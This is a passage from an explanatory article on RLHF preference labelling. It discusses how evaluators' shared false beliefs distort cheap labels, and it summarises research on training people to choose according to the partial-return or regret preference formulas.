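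These thresholds wouldn't apply to evaluators who share a false belief. In the leaflet example, 10,000 cheap labels from mistaken supporters would cost $1,000 and almost certainly produce a majority for leaflet A. Twenty labels from informed supporters would cost $20 and produce a majority for leaflet B about 99% of the time. Prior knowledge of the tasks also helped Mallen and Belrose's larger model overcome errors in the labels. Such a model might have learned how leaflets affect voters, but it is less likely to have learned what a particular town wants.

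They also tried using the good labels on the examples where the model was least certain after training on the cheap labels. This helped at some budgets, but it could miss shared false beliefs, because a model trained on thousands of consistent mistakes may be confident about them. A developer could find such mistakes by collecting cheap labels for every comparison and also giving a random sample of the comparisons to informed evaluators. If 77% of the uninformed group chose leaflet A but only 23% of the informed group did, the developer would know not to rely on the cheap labels for that kind of question.

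### Training evaluators to fit a formula

A developer can try to change how evaluators turn their beliefs and values into a choice, rather than correct the beliefs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people choose according to one of the formulas that developers assume when they train reward models. They focused on partial return, which scores a clip by its rewards, and regret, which scores it by its decisions.

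Participants first learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, so the researchers knew what they were supposed to value. The researchers then tried three methods:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw each clip's partial return or regret while choosing. Their choices fitted the corresponding formula significantly better than those of a control group.
- **Teaching the formula.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked within the same game. When they moved to a new game, only those who had learned partial return still fitted their formula better than the control group, perhaps because regret was too tiring to work out.
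- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant one.

The groups for the last two methods had only nine or ten people each. Even so, the rewards learned from the influenced choices usually led to better behaviour in the game, which suggests the methods often made people's values easier to recover.

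In one exception, people who had learned to calculate partial return made choices that fitted that formula much better than the control group's did in the same game, yet the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. A better fit therefore doesn't guarantee a better account of what people want. In an extreme case, if evaluators followed a developer's instruction to always choose the longer reply, a model that scored replies by length would fit their choices perfectly but provide no information about their values.

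Changing the question can still help by making clear what a choice is about. If evaluators judge only the immediate outcome, their false forecasts have less influence on the data. With the leaflets, however, their choices would then show only which one is more pleasant to read, and nothing about the road. If they were asked which leaflet is the better decision, they would take the road into account, but their answers would also depend on any false belief about how the town will vote.

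Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check the learned rewards because they had taught people the scoring rules. With real evaluators, a developer would need evidence other than the choices evaluators make after training. In the road example, the developer could ask a separate, untrained group to choose between the road definitely being approved and definitely being rejected. If training brought the values inferred from evaluators' leaflet choices closer to that group's answers, it would have revealed the evaluators' values more clearly. Training would just have taught evaluators to behave like the model if the only improvement was in how well the model fit their leaflet choices.
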